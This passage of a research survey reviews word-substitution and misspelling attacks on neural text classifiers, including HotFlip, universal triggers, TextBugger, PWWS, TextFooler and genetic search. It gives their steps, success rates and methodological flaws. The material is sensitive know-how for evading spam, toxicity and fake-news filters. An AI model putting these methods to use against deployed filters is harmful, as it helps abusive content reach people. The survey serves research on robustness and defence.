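The restriction improved accuracy on Elec, RCV1 and Rotten Tomatoes, though Sato and colleagues had expected it to reduce accuracy. It made almost no difference on IMDB and did slightly worse on DBpedia. The gain depends on mixing directions. Moving each word only towards its single best neighbour would have been the easiest perturbation to interpret, but it lost most of the benefit. The IMDB error was then 6.64%, barely better than the 6.69% for a neighbour chosen at random.

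The restricted perturbations are easier to read. On one review, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse". In a test on detecting grammatical errors, the free method's perturbation of "practise" pointed most closely to "UNFORTUNETELY", while the restricted one pointed to "play", which is the correct word there. Sato and colleagues also made actual adversarial texts by swapping only the word with the largest perturbation. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier label a scathing review positive. They show only a handful of such cases and report no attack success rate, so the paper gives little evidence of how well the method works as an attack.

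Barham and Feizi raise the main objections in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*. The weights can be negative, which moves the perturbation away from a neighbour, possibly in a direction where no word lies. The perturbed texts are also less probable than those of the free method. Under an LSTM language model trained on IMDB, perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews, 122.5 for the free method and 123.9 for the restricted one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, add that the optimisation is unstable because words are sparse in embedding space, but they give no measurements.

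### One direction, and fewer words

Barham and Feizi keep the idea of moving towards existing words but allow each word only one direction, and leave most words alone. Their method has these steps:

1. Compute the free perturbation for every word.
2. For each word, find which of its 15 nearest neighbours lies most nearly in the direction of the perturbation, and keep only the part that points towards that neighbour.
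3. Keep the largest perturbations, a quarter of them in the main experiment, and set the rest to zero.

(The paper contradicts itself about the last step. Its prose would discard only the smallest quarter, while its figure and pseudo-code keep only the largest share. The pseudo-code also scales each word's perturbation to the same length, which would leave nothing to rank. Scaling over the whole text, as Miyato and colleagues do, is presumably what they meant.)

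For "good", an unrestricted step of length 0.1 against the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the direction to "fine" and 0.76 with the direction to "decent". The method therefore moves "good" 0.098 toward "fine", which is 0.224 away.

On IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy was 92.69% with pre-training alone, 93.58% with either the free method or Sato and colleagues' method, and 93.54% with the sparse method. Reviews perturbed by the sparse method had a perplexity of 119.0, only 1.1 above that of the original reviews. The three methods' accuracies differ negligibly, and the differences are even harder to interpret because the paper reports the best of at least five runs for each method. The gain in fluency is larger, but much of it must come from leaving three quarters of the words unchanged.

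Barham and Feizi acknowledge that they protect the correct label only indirectly, by limiting how many words move. They also note that, with the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors still lie closer to the original word than to any other. In the example, "good" has moved less than halfway to "fine", so it still rounds to "good". Their printed texts instead show the word each vector moved towards, which helps readers see what the adversary was aiming at. But the classifier was never run on those texts, and its errors on the perturbed vectors don't establish that it would misclassify the words themselves.

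### Rounding at every step

The remaining repair does the rounding during the search. In 2019 Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, looked for a short sequence of words that would mislead a classifier when inserted into any text. They start from random words and go through the data. For each text, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each inserted word's embedding, add the gradient times a step size of 1, and immediately replace the result with the vocabulary word that has the highest cosine with it. (The printed formula minimises the cosine, which would pick the least similar word, but their description and diagram make the intention clear.)

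Every gradient after the first is therefore computed at a real word, and the search ends with text that needs no further rounding. The drawback is that a step too short to reach another word has no effect, because the next step starts from the same place. Rounding by cosine instead of distance can also change which word is chosen. In the invented example, a full step against the gradient moves "good" to (0.2, 0.8), where the nearest word is "plot" by distance and "decent" by cosine.

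The main target was an LSTM that sorted news articles into four topics. A single word at the front of every article, "abandonware", cut its accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. The result varied a good deal with the architecture:

| Words inserted at the front | LSTM, last state | LSTM, mean pooling | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
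| 5 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

A classifier that gives every article the same label scores 25% on four equally common topics, and here that label was nearly always science and technology. The drop to 50% from one word, which the abstract presents as the main finding, holds only for the LSTM that classifies from its last hidden state, and only when the word comes at the start of the article. Accuracy was 88.7% with the word at the end and 92% with it in the middle.

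Unlike most of the earlier experiments, this one has a control. Five words picked at random lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the gradient helped choose more effective words. But the words it found belonged to one topic. When Behjati and colleagues targeted a particular label, one inserted word reduced accuracy to 55.7% for science and technology, but only to between 79% and 85% for the other three. They suggest this is because technical terms rarely occur in other kinds of news. "Abandonware" is good evidence that a story is about technology, but the classifier was wrong to let it outweigh the rest of the article.

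Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from their triggers for sentiment classifiers. They also tried gradient steps with projection and found that the linear estimate converged faster. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) argues that the words such searches insert are meaningless and that a check on meaning would easily detect them. Most readers would also notice a sequence like "three-station, succumbs, supercookies, cypherpunk, virtualisation", which comes from Behjati and colleagues' attack.

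### DeepFool without rounding

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) avoids rounding by applying DeepFool to the text vector, the single vector into which the network condenses the whole text before its final layers. The attack picks the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct class and looks up its synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet. DeepFool then finds the point on the decision boundary nearest to the text vector. The attack runs the network on the text with each synonym in place and keeps the synonym that moves the text vector furthest towards that point. It needs no rounding because every vector it compares comes from a real text.

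On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 96.1% of reviews against a convolutional classifier and 99.1% against a recurrent one, replacing about 3% of the words. Changing "tedious" to "wordy" was enough to change the prediction for one review from negative to positive. On short news articles, the success rates were about 87%, and the attack had to replace about 15% of the words. A dictionary synonym does not always match the sense in which the text uses a word. In one article, "Ready to bet on alternative energy?" became "Prepare to depend on alternative energy?", which has a different meaning.

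## 2018 to 2019: Gradients narrow the search and exact evaluation decides

Meng and Wattenhofer's attack runs the network on a complete text for every synonym it considers, so each comparison is exact but requires a forward pass. The linear estimate compares thousands of swaps with about as much computation as a few passes, but it can be wrong about any of them. Two attacks from this period combine the two methods, using the gradient to select which positions to try and running the classifier to choose each replacement.

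### A search over combinations

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a wrong label and has a candidate set of up to k replacements for each of the n words. Let C(x′) be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label on the altered text x′. The task is then to

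maximise C(x′) over all x′ that change at most m words of x, using only words from the candidate sets

A 71-word review with 15 candidates per word and a limit of 14 changes allows more than 10³⁰ altered texts.

Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If each word has one permitted replacement, each replacement adds a fixed number to a total inside the network, and the score peaks when this total hits one exact value, then finding the best text means finding the right subset of the numbers. According to their proof, restricting C to convex functions does not make the problem easier.

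### What the linear estimate leaves out

The linear estimate turns this into an easy problem. Write gᵢ for the gradient of C with respect to the embedding of word i, eᵢ for that embedding, and e′ᵢ for the embedding of the replacement. Then

C(x′) ≈ C(x) + Σ gᵢ · (e′ᵢ − eᵢ)

where the sum runs over the replaced words. Each term involves a single word, so the attacker can find the best replacement for every word separately, sort the words by the size of their terms, and make the top m swaps. For the 71-word review this takes 1,065 dot products.

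The cost of this shortcut is an error that grows with the square of the distance between the words. If the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of movement in embedding space, then

|error| ≤ (L/2) Σ ‖e′ᵢ − eᵢ‖²

A replacement twice as far away can have four times the error, while its estimated effect only doubles. In the invented example L is 3, and the attacker wants to lower the positive score:

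| Replacement for "good" | Squared distance | Linear estimate | Largest possible error | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.075 | −0.24 |
| decent | 0.45 | −0.42 | 0.675 | +0.12 |
| awful | 8.50 | −2.30 | 12.75 | −13.55 |

The gradient estimates of the change in the positive score are −0.42 for "decent" and −0.18 for "fine", so "decent" looks like the better substitution. But "decent" actually raises the score by 0.12, while "fine" lowers it by 0.24. The error bound shows that the estimate for "fine" is more reliable, because an error of 0.075 can't reverse the sign of −0.18, but an error of 0.675 can easily reverse the sign of −0.42. Running the classifier once with each synonym gives the exact changes and shows that "fine" is the better choice.

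Nobody knows a useful value of L for a real network, so the attacker can't tell in advance which estimates are safe. Limiting substitutions to a list of synonyms doesn't keep the distances small either, because synonyms can lie far apart. A strict limit on distance would reduce the error but, as with rounding, it would exclude many synonyms before it excluded close antonyms.

No value of L exists for some networks, including the many convolutional classifiers that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A unit with z = −0.1 has zero gradient, so the linear estimate is zero for every swap, but a swap that raises z by 1 increases the output to 0.9. The estimate can also be too large. If z = 0.2 and a swap lowers z by 1, the estimated fall in output is 1, but the actual fall is only 0.2.

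Adding up the terms also ignores how the replaced words affect one another, since all the gradients come from the original text. HotFlip's beam search removes that part of the error by computing a new gradient after each swap. It doesn't reduce the error from taking a single long step, which is the error that makes "decent" look better than "fine".

### Trying every swap

The obvious remedy is to drop the estimate and run the classifier on every permitted swap. Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, built such an attack as a greedy search, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment:

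1. For each word in the text, list its 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
2. Put each neighbour into the text in turn, and discard the result if a language model's log-probability for the text moves by more than 2.
3. Run the classifier on all the remaining texts and keep the one with the highest probability for the wrong label.
4. Repeat until that probability reaches 0.7 or half of the words have changed.

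The search uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it would also work as a score-based black-box attack. For a 71-word review, it runs the classifier up to 1,065 times for each word it changes.

Another constraint limits how far the average of the text's word vectors may move, but it is weak in long texts. Swapping one word in a 200-word text moves the average by only 1/200 of the distance between the two words, so even an antonym could pass. The counter-fitted vectors, which push antonyms apart, do most to preserve the meaning.

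The tasks were to recognise spam emails, classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and tell fake news articles from real ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an LSTM with mean pooling and a convolutional network much like Kim's. The "random" columns are a control in which the search picks a permitted swap at random instead of the best one.

| Task | LSTM, clean | LSTM, random | LSTM, attacked | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, random | Convolutional, attacked |
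|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.1 | 98.6 | 39.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 64.5 |
| Yelp | 95.3 | 94.5 | 24.0 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 39.0 |
| Fake news | 93.0 | 94.6 | 37.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 71.0 |

Random synonyms barely affected either network, so the damage comes from the specific words chosen rather than from unusual words in general. The convolutional network withstood the attack better on all three tasks. Max pooling may be part of the reason, because many swaps leave the windows it selects unchanged.

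The altered texts are readable but do not preserve the original meaning. In the altered version of one Yelp review, the customer would return "simply not every friday" instead of "just not every wednesday", and the convolutional network's prediction changed from 81% positive to 100% negative. In a news text, "claim responsibility for shooting" became "petition responsibility for shooting" in one version and "claim responsibility for filming" in another. These substitutions occur because a word's list of neighbours does not depend on the sense in which the text uses it.

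Kuleshov and colleagues had five people label the original and altered versions of each of 100 texts. Accuracy rose from 87% on the originals to 93% on the altered versions for spam, but fell from 93% to 87% for Yelp and from 64% to 58% for fake news. The Yelp result supports the claim that readers would mostly keep the original label. The fake-news result is weak evidence either way, because 64% accuracy on the originals is not far from guessing between two labels.

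### When one swap at a time is good enough

A greedy search never reconsiders a swap, so it can miss the best combination. Lei and colleagues ask when this does little harm, and their answer depends on a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in S. The function f is submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any position i outside B,

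f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

In words, changing a given word helps at least as much early on as it does after other changes.

With diminishing returns, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the largest rise in the score that m changes could produce. At each step, adding all m of the best changes to the current ones would close the gap between the current score and the best score that m changes could reach. Under diminishing returns, at least one of those changes must close at least 1/m of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

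Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The convolutional one has no softmax and no dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its windows do not overlap, its final-layer weights are all non-negative, and every permitted replacement must raise every filter's response. Kim's network breaks most of these conditions, because its windows slide one word at a time and its final layer has both positive and negative weights.

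Even under these conditions, the result seems to hold only for windows of a single word. The proof sketch relies on the claim that taking the maximum over sums of per-word effects preserves diminishing returns, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose a ReLU filter reads two separate windows of two words each, with values 1 and −1, and replacing either word of the second window raises its value by 1.5. One replacement brings the second window to 0.5, so the maximum stays at 1. Both replacements bring it to 2, which doubles the maximum. The second replacement therefore adds more than the first, and a greedy search that tests one swap at a time would find no gain from either.

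The other theorem covers a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning its slope never increases. The hyperbolic tangent and the logistic function are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU is not concave at all. This network is much simpler than the LSTMs that people attack, which have hundreds of hidden units.

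The guarantee also applies only to the increase in the wrong label's score, so it doesn't ensure that the prediction changes. If the best changes would raise that score by 4 and an increase of 3 would flip the prediction, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only about 2.5. The theorems help explain why greedy search works as well as it does, but an attacker can't rely on them against a trained classifier.

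### The gradient picks the positions

The plain greedy search spends most of its runs on words that hardly matter. Lei and colleagues use the gradient to skip them, and they change several words at once. Their candidate sets hold up to 15 paraphrases per word, taken from a set of paraphrase vectors and filtered by distance and by a language model. The gradient-guided greedy attack then runs as follows:

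1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards, and compute for each word the norm of the gradient of the wrong label's probability.
2. Take the five words with the largest norms.
3. Form every combination of replacements for these five words, including those that leave some of them unchanged.
4. Run the classifier on every combination and keep the text with the highest probability for the wrong label.
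5. Repeat from step 1 until that probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has changed its quota of words, usually 20%.

Step 2 borrows the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation, which updates the coordinate with the largest gradient. When a method updates one coordinate at a time, this rule leads to provably faster progress than choosing at random. The norm is a crude guide to which word to replace, and in the invented review it ranks "plot" ahead of "good". That mistake does little harm here because both words would be among the five. Running the classifier on the candidates would then determine whether to change either word, and would show that "fine" is a better replacement than "decent". Step 3 would also find a pair of changes that works only together, like the one in the two-window filter.

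Step 3 could require testing about a million combinations (16⁵), since each of five words can take any of 15 candidates or stay unchanged. The attack took a fraction of a second, so either the filters left most words with only a few candidates or the program tested only some of the combinations. As printed, the loop also never exits if no combination improves on the current text.

In the fairest test of the idea, three methods attacked the convolutional classifier using the same candidate sets and only word replacements. "Gradient only" is a version of Gong and colleagues' method, and "greedy" is Kuleshov and colleagues' search. Each cell shows the attack success rate and the time in seconds.

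| Task | Words the attack may change | Gradient only | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 5% | 9.9% (0.13) | 26.2% (0.79) | 39.7% (0.26) |
| Fake news | 20% | 12.8% (0.21) | 28.4% (1.46) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Spam | 5% | 0.9% (0.03) | 5.1% (0.19) | 12.9% (0.07) |
| Spam | 20% | 3.4% (0.05) | 24.9% (0.33) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp | 5% | 4.2% (0.02) | 12.7% (0.15) | 20.7% (0.02) |
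| Yelp | 20% | 9.1% (0.03) | 45.0% (0.21) | 55.9% (0.05) |

The gradient alone is fast but succeeds much less often. Testing the candidates on the classifier makes the success rate at least three and a half times as high in every row, and at a budget of 20% the combined method takes about a quarter of the greedy search's time. The combined method also succeeds more often than the greedy search, even though it considers only five words in each round and the greedy search considers every word. This is probably because it changes words jointly. On fake news, letting the greedy search change four times as many words raised its success rate by only two points, as one would expect if it often reached texts that no single swap improves much. Lei and colleagues don't test the joint step and the gradient ranking separately, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes.

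### The same attack with rewritten sentences

For the LSTM there is no such comparison of word-level methods. The published figures come from the full attack, which first rewrites whole sentences and then applies the word search. The sentence step runs the classifier on each paraphrase instead of using the gradient, because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words and the gradients then no longer line up with the positions. In the next table, the greedy search uses the same word candidates but may change 50% of the words. The full attack may change 20% of the words and 20% of the sentences, or 60% of the sentences for spam. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

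| Task | Convolutional, clean | Greedy | Full attack | LSTM, clean | Greedy | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 93.1 | 70.5 | 35.4 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| Spam | 99.1 | 63.5 | 48.6 | 99.7 | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Yelp | 93.6 | 41.2 | 23.1 | 96.4 | 29.2 | 30.0 |

The full attack is clearly stronger on the convolutional network. On the LSTM, it leads by about six points for fake news and spam but is slightly behind on Yelp, though it changes far fewer words. It fooled the LSTM on 82% of the news articles, 69% of the emails and 69% of the Yelp reviews that the network had classified correctly.

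Much of this success comes from rewriting sentences rather than from the gradient. On Yelp, changing 10% of the words fooled the LSTM on only about 5% of reviews, and rewriting up to 60% of the sentences beforehand raised that to almost 60%. In one long review of a dog groomer, the attack rewrote a single sentence about prices, so that "big name conglomerates out there" became "big names below", and the LSTM's prediction went from 100% positive to 100% negative. An attack restricted to word substitution would not have found this change.

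Five people judged 60 texts for each task, half of them altered. They correctly labelled all the Yelp reviews and 80% of the emails, with no difference between original and altered texts. For news, their accuracy fell from 70% on the originals to 50% on the altered articles, which is no better than guessing if real and fake articles are equally common. As in the earlier study, the evidence that the correct label survives alteration is good for sentiment and poor for fake news, though the sample is small.

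### TextBugger

TextBugger also uses the gradient only to find positions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, describe one version for attackers who can read the parameters and another for those who can't. The white-box version works like this:

1. Compute the Jacobian and rank the words by the derivative of the correct class's probability. (The formula treats this derivative as a single number per word, although for embeddings it is a vector.)
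2. Take the highest-ranked word and make five altered versions of it. The first four insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a character with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard. The fifth is a different word, one of the five nearest neighbours in GloVe.
3. Run the classifier on the text with each version, and keep the one that lowers the correct class's probability the most.
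4. Give up if the similarity between the new text and the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, has fallen to 0.8 or below. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise move on to the next word in the ranking.

TextBugger ranks the words once and changes them one at a time, unlike the attack of Lei and colleagues. The experiments used IMDB reviews, review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows attack success rates against Kim's convolutional network and an LSTM, and its last column gives the share of words that TextBugger changed. The two rounding attacks follow Gong and colleagues.

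| Dataset and classifier | Random words | Sign noise, rounded | DeepFool, rounded | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 1.3% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.8% | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| Snippets, convolutional | 1.5% | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Snippets, LSTM | 1.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Comments, convolutional | 0.5% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
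| Comments, LSTM | 0.9% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

TextBugger succeeded two to four times as often as rounding. On IMDB it also changed fewer words than sign noise, which altered about 10% of the words. The rounding attacks may not have been at their strongest, since their results depend heavily on the step size, as Gong and colleagues' own figures show.

Four of the five edits in the comparison are misspellings, so it is weaker evidence about word substitution than it seems. A word-level classifier gives every string outside its vocabulary the same vector, the one for unknown words. Changing "foolish" to "fo0lish" therefore amounts to deleting the word for the classifier, while a reader still sees it. Suppose the classifier in the invented example represents unknown words by the vector (0, 0). Misspelling "good" then lowers the positive score by 4, whereas the best synonym lowers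 it by 0.24. An attacker limited to real words of similar meaning has no edit as strong. Exact evaluation also adds little when several misspellings of a word map to the same vector.

Li and colleagues give the frequency of each type of edit only for their attacks on online services, where word substitutions were among the least used. They explain that a substitute must be similar in meaning yet change the score a great deal. Not all the substitutes are synonyms. Li and colleagues describe the GloVe neighbours as "guaranteed to be semantically similar", although opposites can be close neighbours in GloVe. One comment lost its toxic label partly because "hell" became "helled", which is not a synonym.

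Workers on a crowdsourcing platform gave 94.9% of the texts altered by TextBugger the same label as the originals, and labelled 95.5% of unaltered texts correctly, though half of the altered texts came from the black-box version of the attack. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30.1% of the edits and 38.0% of the errors already present in the original texts. TextBugger's altered texts therefore fit the definition of an adversarial example better than those of most attacks of its time, largely because it avoids the problem of finding a good synonym.

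### Retraining on the altered texts

Both groups also added altered texts to the training data. Training with 2,000 of them reduced TextBugger's success rate on IMDB from 90.5% to 15.7% for the convolutional network and from 86.7% to 11.6% for the LSTM. Accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell, by four points for the convolutional network and two for the LSTM. The lower success rates are the share of altered texts that still fooled the retrained networks, which is an easier test for the networks to pass than a new attack designed for them.

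Lei and colleagues altered a fifth of the training texts and found a smaller benefit. The LSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 16.5% to 32.7% on fake news, from 31.1% to 50.1% on spam and from 30.0% to 46.7% on Yelp. The convolutional network gained 21 points on Yelp but only about five on the other two tasks. Misspellings are probably easier to learn to ignore, because a word-level network treats nearly all of them as the same unknown word, while a paraphrase can take many forms that weren't in the training texts.

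## 2018 to 2020: Attacks that only query the classifier, and how gradient attacks compare

TextBugger and the attack of Lei and colleagues use the gradient only to choose which words to try. An attacker who can't read the parameters can instead rank words by deleting or masking each one and measuring how far the class probability falls. Between 2018 and 2020, several score-based black-box attacks used no gradients and brought LSTMs and convolutional networks close to zero accuracy on film reviews. Researchers then began comparing them with gradient attacks, and the results depend heavily on which replacement words each attack could use.

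### Three attacks without gradients

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of altered texts over several generations. Each of the 60 texts starts as the original review with one word changed. To change a word, the program picks a position at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four with the highest language-model probability in that position, and uses the classifier to choose the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The next generation keeps the best text and adds 59 new ones. The program builds each new text by taking each word at random from one of two parent texts, with better texts more likely to be parents, and then changing one word. The attack fails if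 it cannot fool the classifier within 20 generations or without changing more than 20% of the words.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with mean pooling that had 90% accuracy on IMDB reviews, which they cut to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly making the same kind of change to a single text, with no population, succeeded on only 52%. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. In one altered review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting", and the prediction changed from negative to positive.

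Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take candidates from WordNet. Their attack, PWWS, tests every synonym of every word in the original text and records ΔPᵢ, the largest fall in the correct label's probability that any synonym of word i achieves. It also records the saliency Sᵢ, which is the fall when the unknown-word token replaces word i. It then ranks the words by

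Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

and makes the recorded swaps in that order until the label changes. The saliency has little influence on this ranking. If masking one word lowers the probability by 0.2 and masking another has no effect, their softmax weights differ only by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22. The order therefore mostly follows ΔPᵢ, the exact effect of the best synonym.

PWWS cut accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5% for a convolutional network and from 84.9% to 2.0% for a bidirectional LSTM, while changing fewer than 4% of the words. It did less damage when there were more classes. On Yahoo! Answers, which has questions in ten categories, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 53.0%. PWWS can also replace a name or number with a common one of the same type that does not occur in texts with the current label. This rule apparently changed the rating in one negative review from "1/10" to "7", and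 that change alone flipped the prediction. The review is still negative, since the reviewer begs readers not to watch the film, but the attack removed real evidence for that label.

The best known of the three is TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It scores each word by how much the correct label's probability falls when the word is deleted, and adds the rise in the new label's probability if the deletion changes the prediction. It then goes through the words in order of score, skipping stop-words. For each word, it finds up to 50 synonyms whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the word's own vector. It keeps those with the same part of speech and drops any that change the text too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It then runs the classifier on the text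 with each remaining synonym. If any of them change the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

| Dataset (average words) | Convolutional, accuracy before and after | Words changed | LSTM, accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries to the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
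| Short film reviews (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 14.3% | 80.7 → 3.1 | 14.9% | 126 |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 3.5% | 89.8 → 0.3 | 5.1% | 666 |
| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 8.3% | 96.0 → 2.1 | 10.6% | 629 |
| News topics (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 15.2% | 91.3 → 3.8 | 18.6% | 273 |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 | 11.0% | 94.0 → 16.4 | 10.1% | 3,343 |

Two details of the method are unclear. The pseudo-code compares each candidate text with the current, already altered version, so the meaning could drift gradually without failing the similarity test. An earlier version of the paper, *TextFool*, masks words instead of deleting them, yet both versions report identical results for these two networks, including the query counts, so one description presumably doesn't match the program that produced the numbers.

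Deleting or masking a word measures how much the prediction depends on that word, not how much a synonym could change the prediction. PWWS avoids this problem by testing the synonyms before it ranks the words, but this requires many queries.

### Counting the queries

Take a text of 200 words with 50 candidates for each word, and suppose that the attack has to change ten of them. The numbers of classifier runs are roughly these:

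| Method | Runs before the first change | Runs for ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search over every swap | 10,000 | about 98,000 |
| PWWS | 10,200 | 10,210 |
| TextFooler | 250 | 700 |
| Gradient ranking, then exact evaluation | 50, and one backward pass | 500, and one backward pass |
| Linear estimate alone | one forward and one backward pass | ten forward and ten backward passes |

TextFooler uses 200 runs to rank the words and 50 for each word it tries to replace. The last row is for an attacker who recomputes the gradient after every swap. The genetic algorithm doesn't fit the table because its number of runs depends on the population, not the length of the text. At four runs per new member, it needs at most about 5,000.

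A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, so the gradient replaces 200 deletion runs with computation equal to two or three. It can also replace the 500 runs that test the candidates, but only if the attacker relies on the gradient's linear estimate. In practice TextFooler needs fewer queries than this count, because its filters remove many candidates. On IMDB it queried the LSTM 666 times per review, and about a third of those queries must have gone to ranking the words.

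Using the backward pass has not always been faster. In their 2017 work on hot phrases, Liang and colleagues needed 116 hours to find the phrases for all 14 classes with gradients and 107 hours with queries. The two methods also produced different words. In one set of reviews, only finding words with gradients turned up "disappointed" and "terrible", and in another set, only finding them with queries turned up "beautiful" and "charming".

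### A gradient attack that swaps words one at a time

Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, tried to improve on rounding attacks, which change many words at once. Their "Global Search" looks for a perturbation δ of all the embeddings E in a review that changes the classifier's output f while staying small:

J(δ) = (f(E) − f(E + δ))² + λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂‖E − (E + δ)‖

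After each gradient step, the program records the real word nearest to each perturbed embedding. Once the perturbed embeddings change the classifier's prediction, the program sorts the original words by the size of their perturbations. Starting with the largest, it replaces each word with the most recently recorded one that is not too far from the original, and it stops as soon as the text with these replacements changes the prediction.

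The printed method has errors. The two penalties are the same quantity, since E − (E + δ) = −δ. The algorithm also starts from δ = 0, where the squared difference has zero gradient, so as written the search would never move. Its update subtracts the gradient, which would shrink the difference that the attack is meant to enlarge. The program that produced the results must have worked differently.

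Tsai and colleagues attacked a copy of Kim's convolutional network on 500 IMDB reviews. Global Search, their white-box method, fooled it on 72%, a greedy search on 65% and random misspellings on 6%. The greedy search uses only the classifier's output, so it is effectively a black-box method. It is weak because it starts at the first word and takes any swap that helps, without checking whether changing a later word would help more. They conclude that white-box methods are "not as powerful as the black-box algorithms", but their white-box method did better in this experiment, and they ran no stronger black-box attack that could support the claim. They also asked 15 volunteers to judge altered texts, but the survey covered only two reviews.

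### Six attacks at the same accuracy

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues compared the quality of the texts produced by six attacks: Global Search, HotFlip, TextFooler, and the rounding attacks of Gong and colleagues with sign noise, gradient noise and DeepFool. Attacks that change more words fool the classifier more often but produce worse text, so Xu and colleagues tuned each attack to bring the classifier down to roughly the same accuracy before comparing the texts.

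They used three classifiers: a bidirectional LSTM with mean pooling, the same network with an attention layer that learns to give some words more weight in the average, and a convolutional network. They tested all three on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, but only the attention LSTM on Yelp reviews of up to 200 words and on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

Three automatic measures compare each altered text with its original. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences the two have in common. Semantic similarity is the cosine between their Universal Sentence Encoder vectors, multiplied by 100. The fluency score is the change in how probable a language model finds the text, so it is best when close to zero. On the short Yelp reviews the attention LSTM started with 96.8% accuracy, and these are the results for the strongest setting:

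| Attack | Accuracy left | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign noise, rounded | 72.7 | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |
| Gradient noise, rounded | 77.8 | 4.6 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| DeepFool, rounded | 72.1 | 3.1 | −28.5 | −12.6 |
| Global Search | 75.3 | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 |
| HotFlip | 75.3 | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TextFooler | 73.6 | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

The rounding attacks replaced nearly the whole review, which rules them out in this form. The reviews average 34 words, and swapping one word in the middle of a text that long gives a BLEU of about 92, two separate words about 84 and three about 76. Based on their BLEU scores, HotFlip changed two or three words in a typical successful attack, and TextFooler one or two. The two attacks differ much more in semantic similarity than in BLEU, because HotFlip's words had little to do with the ones they replaced. In an example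 from the group's 2021 paper, by Xu and colleagues, HotFlip turned "hard to deal with" into "ginko to deal with" and TextFooler turned it into "tough to deal with", and BLEU gives both swaps the same score.

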